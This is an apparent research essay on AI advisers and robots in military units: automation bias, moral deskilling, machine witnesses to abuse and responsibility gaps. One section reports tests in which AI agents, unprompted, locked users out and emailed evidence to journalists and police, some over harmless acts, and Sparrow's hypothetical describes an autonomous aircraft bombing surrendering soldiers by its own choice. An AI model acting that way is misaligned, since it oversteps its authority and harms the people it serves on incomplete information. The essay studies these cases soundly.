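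In the easier rounds, where the aircraft's features were visible, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right. The civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of civilians would follow it, after allowing for differences such as their scores in practice. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they had read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

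This is some evidence that military education helps, but the civilians did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so three years of public experience with chatbots may explain part of the gap.

The tasks also differed, which probably matters more than who took part. Kahn's cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's players had only a fading memory of a symbol. An adviser that marks the supposed rifle on the image, rather than reporting only "enemy", gives a soldier something to check. But checking takes time, and Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, noted that operators of some air defence systems have only seconds to authorise an attack, and that people rely on automated systems more uncritically under stress. An officer who approves every recommendation in those conditions has little real control.

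Ignoring good advice can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement. In the experiment, cadets failed to adopt correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilian participants in 45.1 per cent. This measure doesn't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. Still, training that makes soldiers sceptical of bad advice doesn't seem to make them better at accepting good advice.

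### Role model, adviser, partner, delegate

Giving advice is only one way in which a machine can lead people to behave worse. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan's review, which appeared in 2021, distinguishes four roles:

- A role model changes people's idea of what is normal. If a sentry robot fires at everyone who approaches a fence, soldiers nearby may come to think that approaching the fence is reason enough to shoot. The evidence that adults copy machines was mixed when the review appeared, and it came from tasks with no moral side.
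- An adviser recommends a course of action. In one large experiment, an AI's advice to break a rule for profit was as effective as a human's.
- A partner takes part in the act, so that people can share both the benefit and the blame. People cheat more with a human partner than alone, but researchers had hardly studied machine partners.
- A delegate does the job for someone who need not look at how it is done, like the machines that reported die rolls for people who wanted to cheat.

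The review raised more concern about machines as partners and delegates than as role models and advisers. Machine advisers seemed to corrupt people about as much as human advisers do, whereas delegating to a machine makes it easy for people to do harm from a distance and still think well of themselves. The finding that people feel less responsible when a machine shares a decision fits that concern.

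One machine can play several of these roles in an afternoon. Software that identifies a vehicle as hostile is an adviser. If the operator then lets it time the attack, it becomes a delegate, and if it attacks the next ten vehicles of the same type and nobody objects, the platoon may take its behaviour as a standard. Bode similarly argues that across whole armies, where governments set no rules, soldiers' everyday habits of working with machines come to define what they regard as appropriate.

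According to the review, a machine can also influence far more people than a human can. A patrol commander who likes killing corrupts one patrol, but an adviser that is slightly too ready to classify young men as fighters could have the same small effect on every platoon in the army. An army could also correct that adviser everywhere with one update, which it can't do with its sergeants.

### Losing the habit of judgement

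So far the danger has been bad advice. The moral deskilling that Güneysu fears could happen even if the advice were always good.

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, based that worry on Aristotle's view that people become honest or brave by practice, usually with the guidance of someone who already is. Practice teaches them to recognise what a situation demands, such as whether mercy is safe or would get someone killed. Soldiers need this skill as well as good intentions, since a soldier who wants to spare civilians may still fail to notice that a man with a shovel is a farmer. Vallor thought soldiers could lose this skill even if a human supervised the machine and could stop it.

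She also thought that ideals such as courage and compassion help separate soldiers from criminals and mercenaries, encourage enemies to show each other some restraint, and let a society welcome its soldiers home. An army whose machines behaved perfectly could still lose these benefits if its members no longer knew how to behave well themselves.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) acknowledged that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. Automation took skills from factory machinists, but computers relieved many office workers of filing and copying and gave them harder work. She argued that technology could also improve people's moral skills, although she thought markets and culture were not pushing it in that direction.

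There is still little evidence either way. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most of the literature on moral deskilling consists of conceptual argument and narrative reviews. One of the few exceptions it described was a study of a classroom, a very different setting from a military checkpoint. Tossell and colleagues gave cadets an adviser for three months, which might be long enough for them to form a habit of relying on it. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to take the adviser away afterwards and compare those cadets' unaided decisions with those of cadets who had never had one.

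Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objected to Vallor's account on different grounds. He thought new technology was more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. For example, an army that disbands its human target analysts may have nobody left who can challenge the software, however conscientious its officers are.

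Vallor's argument also depends on what soldiers learn from making the decisions that machines would take over. In the Australian patrols where new soldiers had to shoot a prisoner, they learned to kill and to lie about it. Such a patrol would lose nothing worth keeping if machines made its decisions instead, but a squad with a good sergeant could lose a lot.

A machine adviser could give soldiers practice in judgement instead of taking it away. One that prompts a lieutenant to consider who else might be in the building, or sets out the case for and against a strike, leaves the decision to the lieutenant and may improve it. Tossell and colleagues recommended this kind of design, with the competing values shown at the same time. Their cadets gave reasons for their choices, and no more than 8 per cent of the explanations at either stage amounted to saying that they were following the adviser.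 But people can easily find reasons for a choice that somebody else has suggested, so this is weak evidence that the advice made them think.

Holbrook and colleagues suggested making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only if they ask for it. Their own experiments suggest that deciding first is not enough. Participants had as much time as they liked to choose an answer before the robot gave its own, but they had no way to check who was right, and most changed their answers when the robot contradicted them.

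### When the machine urges restraint and the squad doesn't

In Bell's study, soldiers shifted towards restraint when comrades objected to a strike. Nobody seems to have tested whether a machine's objection would have the same effect when the comrades favour the strike, for example if the machine classifies the people in a house as civilians but a squad that has just lost a friend is sure they are fighters. The closest studies tested civilians rather than soldiers, and in none of them did a machine advise restraint to a group that wanted to use force.

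In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly a group and a machine influence people's moral judgments. They gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered alone, some on a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answer, and some after hearing a synthetic voice that they believed to be an AI. The voice gave either its answer alone or its answer with a sentence or two of justification.

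On a scale where a lower score means more conformity, people averaged 1.12 with the six actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. An AI adviser that gives reasons may therefore be almost as persuasive as six people, at least when those people are strangers on a screen. But each participant faced either the group or the AI, so the result doesn't show whom people would follow if the two disagreed.

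Other research suggests that the squad would influence a soldier more than the machine would. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) reviews studies in which people tended to follow human peers rather than robots, and followed a robot's advice mainly when little seemed to depend on it. A soldier also has to live with the squad afterwards. Squadmates are likely to blame anyone who sides with the machine and lets a fighter escape, and the machine cannot offer friendship or protection in return.

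But a machine's warning may restrain a squad without persuading everyone in it. It could give a reluctant soldier a better excuse than weakness, which most of the men who avoided the shooting at Józefów pleaded. It is safer to say "The system has them as civilians" than "I think this is murder", and once one soldier has objected, others may admit their own doubts. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly found that a single dissenting opinion in a panel of AI advisers made people less likely to conform and more likely to reconsider.

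The study closest to the situation of a junior soldier with doubts is Lee, Hwang and colleagues' *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to discuss decisions such as whom to promote. In one version, a chatbot questioned the majority's view at regular intervals. The atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send objections privately to the chatbot, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then participated more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied.

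For an army, this suggests that a machine should raise its own objections rather than pass on a private's. The study was mainly about how the junior members experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show that the objections would change a decision. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment on group decisions by Chiang and colleagues, in which a chatbot acting as devil's advocate led groups to examine the information more carefully and, under the right conditions, could improve their predictions of risk. The result may not carry over to soldiers, because those groups had time to talk and the right answer did not require them to let a suspected enemy go.

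Researchers could adapt Bell's survey to fill the gap. All the soldiers would read about the same strike, but the versions would differ in whether their comrades favoured or opposed it and whether a machine recommended it, advised against it or offered no opinion. With six versions, about 600 soldiers would be needed for a hundred to read each one, roughly as many as in Australia. The version in which comrades favour the strike and the machine advises against it would be the most informative.

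A squad may learn to ignore such a machine over months of working with it, which a survey would miss. For example, a patrol might take aim at 100 people over a tour, 90 of them fighters and 10 civilians. If the adviser warns against shooting 9 of the civilians and 18 of the fighters, only 9 of its 27 warnings are right. Soldiers who obey every warning spare 9 civilians but let 18 fighters go, some of whom will shoot at them later. They will remember the mistaken warnings, but they may never find out that a correct one saved a civilian.

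## Would more misconduct be reported if a machine were watching?

A squad can ignore a machine's warning not to shoot, but the machine may still record what the squad does next. Arkin gave this as one reason to expect that robots could make war more humane. He argued that robots working beside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct "independently and objectively" and report abuses, and that their presence alone might lead soldiers to commit fewer. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, more confidently described robots as "unblinking observers" that would discourage atrocities.

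Machines might increase reporting without deterring abuse, but deterrence depends partly on reporting, because soldiers who find that recordings have no consequences will stop worrying about the robot. For a recording to have consequences, the machine's sensors have to capture the act, and software or a person has to recognise that it may be a crime. People then have to keep the record, review it and act on it.

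No army seems to have tested a robot as a witness to misconduct. The evidence comes from experiments with civilians, a trial with police officers, interviews with soldiers about their own health, simulations with AI agents, and a few killings in Afghanistan that soldiers' cameras happened to record.

### Between the act and the investigation

A robot can record only what happens near it. Robots that make first contact with the enemy will usually be somewhere else when soldiers search a house or guard a prisoner. A scout vehicle on the next hill would probably have missed the killings by Australian patrols in Afghanistan. A robot that carries supplies or watches a holding area would be better placed to record misconduct, although armies don't buy such robots for that purpose.

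A machine that sees a crime may not recognise it as one. Sharkey argued in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that a machine could use its sensors to detect that something was human, or at least an animal, but not much more, and that it would misread scenes such as children forced to carry empty rifles or insurgents burying their dead. Current AI models can describe scenes like these from video, so the argument is somewhat weaker now. But whether an act is a crime often depends on facts the video doesn't show. Shooting a man on the ground is murder if he has surrendered, but may be lawful if he is reaching for a grenade. A machine witness doesn't have to settle that question, however, as long as it passes the scene on to somebody who can.

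Software could also find signs of a crime that no camera recorded. At My Lai, the company captured far too few weapons for the number of enemy dead the Army reported. A program that read every unit's reports could flag such a mismatch the same evening.

Keeping the record may be the step most open to sabotage. The Australian patrols planted weapons to falsify their records. According to a 2022 BBC investigation, British special forces staff permanently deleted an unknown quantity of data from a server shortly before military police arrived to examine it. A robot could immediately send its video out of the unit's reach, but only while its radio link worked.

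Police body cameras in Washington, DC, show how much work it would be to review the footage. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports that officers with cameras each uploaded an average of 665 videos a year, with an average length of over 11 minutes, or about 120 hours of video per officer. At that rate, the 1,189 officers assigned cameras in the trial would have produced some 145,000 hours in a year, enough to occupy 85 full-time reviewers. An army with cameras on its robots would need software to choose what people watch.

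Suppose a platoon's robots record 1,000 encounters with civilians, and soldiers commit abuse in five of them. Software that flags four of the five and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would produce about 24 flags, 20 of them mistaken. That many false alarms would make the software useless for advising soldiers during a firefight, but they would be tolerable in a later review, because one person could check 24 short clips in a day, as long as a flag did not automatically start an investigation.

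### Two killings on helmet cameras

In September 2011 a British Royal Marine, Sergeant Alexander Blackman, shot a badly wounded Taliban fighter in Helmand province. Another marine's helmet camera recorded the killing, along with Blackman telling the others to keep it to themselves. Nobody in the patrol reported it. Civilian police found the video about a year later on a serviceman's laptop, during an unrelated inquiry. A court martial convicted Blackman of murder in 2013, and in 2017 an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter because of diminished responsibility.

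In May 2012 a dog handler's helmet camera recorded an Australian special forces soldier standing over an Afghan man, Dad Mohammad, who was lying in a wheat field. The soldier asked several times whether to shoot him, and then shot him. A military investigation accepted that the killing was self-defence. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation showed the footage in March 2020, and police charged a former soldier with murder three years later.

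In both cases the camera recorded the act clearly, and anyone who watched the video could tell that it needed investigating. Reporting failed because the recordings stayed with people who had reasons to protect the unit. The cameras also did not prevent either killing, even though the men wearing them stood a few steps away. Soldiers may forget a camera under stress, or they may trust the person wearing it. If a machine sent its video directly to investigators, soldiers could no longer rely on that trust, but they might still forget the camera under stress.

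These two cases became public because somebody eventually found or leaked the video. Nobody can tell how many similar recordings soldiers have deleted, or how often a camera made someone hold back.

### Cheating in front of a robot

Experiments can show whether a robot's presence restrains people, at least from cheating for small sums. In 2015 Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues tested 60 people in Pittsburgh for *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*. A screen showed two groups of dots for just over a second, and participants had to say which had more dots. In some rounds they earned ten cents for choosing one side and one cent for the other, whether or not they were right, though the instructions still asked them to be accurate. They did this alone, with the experimenter in the room, or with a robot that had two animated eyes on a screen and moved its head. Neither the experimenter nor the robot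 could see their answers.

Hoffman and colleagues measured cheating by subtracting the errors that cost people money from the errors that earned them money. The difference was 28.6 per cent of rounds for people who were alone, 20.1 per cent for those with the experimenter and 19.9 per cent for those with the robot. The robot therefore seemed to deter cheating as well as a person did.

The result is weaker than it looks, because the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the robot and experimenter groups and used a one-sided test. Such a test makes significance easier to reach by halving the p-value. In a broader comparison, people's accuracy did not differ between the three groups. People also felt less guilty afterwards with the robot than with the experimenter (1.5 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale), which presumably makes them less likely to own up.

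Forlizzi, Saensukopa and colleagues then tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Let's Be Honest* (2016). They put a tray of snacks marked "Reserved" in a student common area and left it unattended, beside a person, or beside a tall balancing robot with a face, for three sessions each. Of the people who looked at the table, 8 per cent took a snack when it was unattended, 7 per cent in front of the robot and 2 per cent in front of the person.

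The robot seems useless as a guard mainly because of one session, in which 13 of the 15 thefts in front of it happened. In the other two sessions, only 2 of the 117 people who looked took anything, which is as few as with the human observer. Three sessions of each kind are too few to show how often a session with so many thefts would happen again.

People's comments and actions in front of the robot are more revealing than the percentages. One student told a friend that it wasn't listening, so they could take a cookie. Another had a friend turn the robot round first. Forlizzi and colleagues suggested that people obey a rule either because they might get caught or because they care what others think of them. Only the first reason applies to a robot, and it stops applying once people decide that the robot can't catch them. People saw the human observer as someone who would judge them.

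*Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot* (Petisca, Leite and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a robot that visibly notices cheating deters it better than one that only looks around. In the study, 123 people in Sweden guessed whether the higher number on a die would land on top or underneath. They made the guess in their heads and reported it after seeing the result, so they could easily lie. Some played alone, some beside a humanoid robot that took no notice of their choices, and some beside the same robot when it reacted to suspiciously high scores. People cheated less beside the robot that reacted than when they were alone, but the other robot made no difference.

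The robot could not detect lying directly, so the researchers set a threshold score that only 5 per cent of honest players would reach in a round of 12 throws. An honest player would have about a 19 per cent chance of reaching it at least once over four rounds. A system that deters people by reacting to suspicious patterns will accuse some innocent people, and a soldier wrongly flagged for abuse has much more to lose than a player in a dice game.

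Other research is mixed on whether machines make people more honest. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to be dishonest with a machine than with a human, whether or not the machine had human features. The 2025 paper also suggests that a machine that checks people's statements might reduce cheating, because people may expect it to spot lies better than a human would. Both can be true if people lie more easily to a machine that they don't expect to catch them.

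### Police officers with cameras

Police work is closer to soldiering than a dice game is, and the Washington trial is much larger than any experiment with a robot. The city's police department randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers, in every district of the city. Yokum and colleagues then compared officers with and without cameras for about seven months. They expected officers who knew they were on camera to use less force and receive fewer complaints.

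Cameras had no clear effect on officers' uses of force or on complaints. The best estimate was that they increased uses of force by 74 a year for every 1,000 officers, but the margin of error ran from about 97 fewer to about 245 more. For complaints the estimate was 57 more, also within the margin of error. Cameras also made no clear difference to how many complaints the authorities upheld or how many arrests led to prosecution.

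Officers assigned cameras uploaded almost fifty times as many videos as the others, so failure to use the cameras can't explain the lack of effect. Yokum and colleagues considered whether officers without cameras had behaved better because colleagues with cameras were present, since the two groups answered about a third of calls together. But neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and security cameras may already have had whatever effect cameras can have. The researchers analyzed nighttime separately, when fewer people are filming, and found no effect then either.

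That last explanation matters for armies because soldiers patrolling a village usually face far fewer other cameras than police in an American capital. A robot might therefore be the first camera there. But the police knew that courts and journalists could ask for their videos, and soldiers abroad have less reason to expect that.

The trial can't fully show whether cameras change reporting, because its figures for force came from the officers' own reports. If cameras led officers to use less force but report more of it, the two effects could cancel out. Yokum and colleagues thought it implausible that a large change in unreported force would leave reported force almost the same.

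Cameras may increase the use of force if the people wearing them choose when to record. In 2016 Barak Ariel and colleagues reanalysed ten trials of police cameras. Compared with officers without cameras, use of force was 37 per cent lower where officers followed the rule to keep recording and 71 per cent higher where they chose when to record. The researchers did not assign anyone to follow or break the rule, so the forces that followed it may simply have had better officers. The problem may be smaller with a robot that someone else controls, because a soldier can't switch it off as easily as a helmet camera.

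### Telling a machine

A machine could also increase reporting by listening. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, studied National Guard soldiers who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The US Army asks returning soldiers about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. The answers go into the soldier's medical record, and many soldiers fear that saying yes will hurt their careers.

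Twenty-nine soldiers answered the official form and an anonymous version. They then talked to a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked the same things in conversation, nodded, and followed up on their answers. The equipment failed for five of them, and the remaining 24 admitted more symptoms to the virtual interviewer than on either form. A second sample had 132 people, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Veterans more open with a virtual human than a survey*, and the difference there was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance.

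Lucas and colleagues attributed the greater disclosure in the interview to its combination of anonymity, which the official form lacks, and rapport, which a form can't create. But everybody did the interview after the anonymous form, so people may also have disclosed more because they remembered more the second time, or when talking at length.

These soldiers were admitting something about themselves, whereas someone who reports a comrade puts another person at risk and may lose friends. The researchers had also promised that nobody outside the team would see the recordings, but a report of a crime is of little use unless an investigator sees it. In an earlier experiment by Lucas's group, people disclosed more when they believed the virtual interviewer was automatic than when they believed a person was operating it. People are encouraged to talk to a machine because no human is listening,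 but a reporting system eventually has to involve a human.

An army might avoid this problem by letting soldiers discuss what they saw without that counting as a report. A private could describe the incident to a confidential system, learn whether it sounded like a crime and what protection a witness would have, and only then decide whether to report it. Some soldiers who stay silent don't know they have to report what they saw, and such a system would help them most.

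### AI agents that report on their own

So far the machine has only recorded or listened, and humans have decided what to report. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email, can also report wrongdoing without being asked.

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described this behaviour in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4. Testers put the model in simulated situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it control of a computer, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. It often locked the users out of their systems or emailed evidence of the wrongdoing to journalists and the police. Earlier models had sometimes done this too, but less readily. Anthropic warned that such reporting could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

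Later tests confirmed that AI models can report wrongdoing. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others in simulated situations, and tried it on 14 models. Whether a model reported wrongdoing depended heavily on how much freedom its role gave it and on whether the organisation's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers thought that these models might be responding to a scenario's resemblance to a whistleblower story rather than weighing the harm.

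*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, examined when agents fail to report misconduct. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. Agents reported more when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less when their task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow.

A military machine would work under much the same conditions, with a demanding task, strict procedures and many tools, so it might work through the evidence of a crime without reporting it. An army that told it to act boldly would get more reports, but also more false ones, possibly sent to the wrong people. All these tests used simulated workplaces, and most of the evidence was in documents. It is unknown how often an agent would recognise the abuse of a prisoner in a patrol's radio traffic.

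Anthropic has since asked its model Claude to rule out, for now, reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. The request appears in the constitution it published in January 2026, a statement of how Claude should behave. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports. A machine witness in an army would therefore need explicit instructions about which acts to report and to whom.

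### How many witnesses does a squad need?

Before their ethics training, 36 per cent of the soldiers in the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant. If five such soldiers saw a comrade beat a prisoner and each decided independently, the chance that all five would stay silent is 0.64⁵, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one would report it is about 89 per cent. With three witnesses it is about 74 per cent.

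If two machines replace two of the five soldiers, the unit keeps its 89 per cent chance of a report only if each machine leads to a report as often as the soldier it replaced, 36 per cent of the time. For that to happen, its sensors must pick up the act, something or someone must recognise it, the record must survive and somebody must review it. If these four steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 77 per cent of the time. If the first three never fail but reviewers look at only a tenth of the recordings, the machine leads to a report 10 per cent of the time.

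The two machines would probably also run the same software, so if poor light kept one from detecting an event, it would keep the other from detecting it too. If they always fail together, two machines provide no more evidence than one.

The weakest assumption is that soldiers decide independently whether to report. Where silence is a group norm, their decisions depend on one another's. In the extreme case, either everyone would report or no one would, and the chance of a report is 36 per cent however many soldiers are present. The table compares this case with independent decisions.

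| Who sees the beating | Chance of a report if soldiers decide independently | Chance of a report if soldiers all act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Five soldiers | 89% | 36% |
| Three soldiers | 74% | 36% |
| Three soldiers and two machines, each leading to a report 36% of the time | 89% | 74% |
| The same, but the machines always fail together | 83% | 59% |
| Three soldiers and two machines, each leading to a report 10% of the time | 79% | 48% |

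In a unit whose members decide independently whether to report, replacing two of five soldiers with machines that rarely lead to a report makes reporting less likely. In a unit whose members protect one another, the same replacement makes reporting more likely, because removing two soldiers doesn't reduce the chance of a report and a machine doesn't share the norm against reporting. The benefit is therefore largest in the units that most need it. *Studying the opposing effects of robot presence on human corruption* (Roizman, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) proposed a similar idea, that another person's presence can restrain people or draw them into wrongdoing together, while a robot's presence might only restrain them. The paper described an experiment, then in progress, to test this.

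Real units probably fall between the extremes. Suppose that in half of all units nobody would ever report, and in the other half each soldier would report 72 per cent of the time. The average is still 36 per cent. Five witnesses would then produce at least one report 50 per cent of the time and three witnesses 49 per cent, so the two extra witnesses make little difference.

The 36 per cent figure is also based on what soldiers said they would do, and people report much less than they predict. If the true figure were 5 per cent, at least one of five independent witnesses would report misconduct 23 per cent of the time, and at least one of three only 14 per cent. Machines would then have a much lower standard to meet.

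But machines could also make soldiers less likely to report misconduct. Soldiers who think the robot has recorded everything may leave the reporting to it, which is a form of diffusion of responsibility. If three soldiers and two machines each had an independent 36 per cent chance of reporting an incident, the chance of at least one report would be 89 per cent. If diffusion of responsibility cut each soldier's chance to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to 79 per cent.

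Training compares well with machines on these figures. If three independent witnesses each reported at the brigade's post-training rate of 58.9 per cent, at least one would report 93 per cent of the time, more often than with five untrained witnesses. Sharkey argued that armies would do better to spend money on ethics training and on monitoring troops than on robots with a conscience. An army can pay for both, but training works through the soldiers' own norms, so it helps least in a patrol whose leader enforces silence.

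### Distrust and concealment

Lin and colleagues raised the main objection to their own proposal, which is that soldiers may trust a robot and one another less if they know it records and reports their actions. A soldier unsure why a comrade acted might withhold justified help to avoid appearing in a recording of what turns out to be a crime. This resembles the worry of the soldiers in Iraq who said that fear of an investigation made people hesitate before shooting.

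Lin and colleagues rightly replied that soldiers should not be giving each other unlawful support anyway, but this doesn't help the soldier who hesitates to give lawful support. A recording could do more, because it protects people who acted properly. The ethics training in Iraq made the same point about investigations. Whether soldiers believe it will depend on how commanders use the first few recordings. If a sergeant uses them to punish swearing or a missing helmet, the squad will treat the robot as an informer.

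An army could reduce this danger by sealing the recordings and opening them only after a complaint, a civilian's death or a flag that a reviewer has confirmed. The army would be less likely to catch abuse that nobody complains about, but soldiers could still grumble about their officers within the robot's hearing, and such grumbling is part of how they become friends.

A machine could also make it safer for a human to report misconduct. If only three people saw a beating, the accused can easily work out who reported it, but if a robot was there too, each of the three can let the others believe that the report came from the machine. Many service members who report assaults believe they have suffered retaliation, so this protection might encourage more people to report than the recording itself would.

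The objection that soldiers could hide misconduct from the robot is harder to answer. Soldiers who intend to harm a prisoner can do it where the robot can't go, send the robot on an errand, or turn it round, as the student did before taking a cookie. They can also destroy it, as the Marines in González's story did with a faulty one. Police officers can be asked why a camera was off, but a platoon under fire has many believable explanations for why its robot recorded nothing.

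Hiding abuse from a robot takes planning, so a robot would probably do more to prevent an angry blow than a planned execution. It could also make planned crimes riskier, since a gap in the recordings when a prisoner died would be a reason to investigate. Investigators could check whether each unit's robots lose video more often when prisoners are present than at other times. A few gaps would mean nothing, but a patrol whose cameras failed mainly around prisoners would need to explain why.

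Who receives the recordings matters as much as where the robot is. A recording that went straight to more senior officers might have exposed the Australian patrol commanders. At Haditha, where the battalion commander was part of the problem, the recording would have had to go to someone outside the battalion. Whoever receives a recording may have a legal duty to act on it, but a unit that controls the file can prevent anyone from receiving it.

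## Who is blamed when a mixed team does wrong?

Suppose an investigator does receive a recording of a robot firing on men with their hands up while its operator sat in a dugout a mile away. The investigator has to ask who deserves blame, who is legally liable and whose duty it was to stop the shooting, and the answers can differ.

In a chapter on civilian harm, Devitt (2022) sets out the usual test for blame. People deserve blame for a harm if they helped to cause it, acted wrongly, understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to choose. Acting wrongly includes acting recklessly (foreseeing the harm and doing nothing) or negligently (never considering it).

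Legal liability follows narrower rules. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) distinguishes civil liability, which usually ends in compensation, from criminal liability, which can end in prison. In one of its scenarios, a pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones assessed the vehicles as military, but the convoy is carrying refugees. A state could owe the victims compensation even if the pilot had committed no crime.

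A unit's shared duty to prevent wrongs applies before anything has happened. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that only moral agents, meaning actors that can reflect on their reasons and act on that reflection, can have duties or deserve blame. In Erskine's view, individual people and some formal organisations, such as states, are moral agents, but today's machines are not. If machines fill three of the nine places in a squad, the duty that nine people used to share therefore falls on six.

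Nobody seems to have studied how soldiers or courts assign blame after a crime in a real mixed unit. The evidence comes from philosophical argument, online surveys of civilians, a few real disasters, the law and a small trial with soldiers.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous machine causes harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, starting from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. For example, a driver who maintains a car properly is not to blame if a wheel comes off. Matthias argued that the makers and users of machines that learn may likewise have too little control to be blamed for what the machines do.

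Robert Sparrow applied this to war in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
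2. The programmers are not responsible, because the machine learns from experience and makes choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the machine chose the target itself.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer.
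5. Nobody is therefore responsible, so armies should not use such weapons.

The argument applies to far fewer machines than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't apply to the remote-controlled guns of Ukraine's NC13 unit, because a human decides when they fire. It also doesn't apply to a robot that shoots the wrong people because nobody tested it properly, since whoever sent it into the field was negligent.

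Most critics attack the third premise. Johannes Himmelreich, for example, argues that commanders can be responsible because they control whether to deploy the weapon, and Sven Nyholm compares them to supervisors, who are sometimes responsible for what the people under them do. Sparrow had anticipated the objection that commanders accept the risk, as they do with artillery shells that may land in the wrong place. He replied that the more freely a machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choices.

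A commander who accepts a risk is responsible for something, but not for murder. Suppose that 100 commanders each use a well-tested weapon 100 times, and that it kills unlawfully once in 10,000 uses. On average there will be one unlawful killing, and the commander in charge of that mission will have done exactly what the other 99 did. Punishing that commander as a killer would be punishing bad luck. A commander can be just as innocent when a human soldier unexpectedly murders a prisoner, but in that case the soldier can be punished for the murder.

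The commanders and the officials who approved the weapon can still answer for deciding that one unlawful killing in 10,000 uses was acceptable. Some philosophers, including Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, accept that gaps in responsibility may arise but think a weapon's benefits can outweigh them.

Another reply is that many people share the responsibility. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the use of force into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself, with someone making a decision at each. But sharing responsibility this way can leave nobody with enough of the blame to matter, which philosophers call the "problem of many hands". Devitt draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed this problem among four ways in which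 computers weaken accountability. The other three are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it.

The army itself could also carry the blame. The political scientist Neta Crawford argues that much of the harm to civilians in war results from rules of engagement, procedures and training, and that armies hide this by blaming a few "bad apples". Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt. It can't go to prison either, but it can pay compensation and change its rules, which may protect civilians in future better than jailing a lieutenant would.

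### Whom people blame

Whatever philosophers conclude, victims' families, soldiers and voters will probably want to blame someone. John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. He feared that people would then punish the wrong person or lose trust in the law.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's story into an experiment with 307 people recruited online in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to bomb a metal factory, but the pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers instead. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the others it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants rated how wrong the act was and how responsible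 the pilot and the general were, on seven-point scales.

People judged the act about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and near it in Japan. The general got more blame for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the human-robot team got about as much blame as the human-human team.

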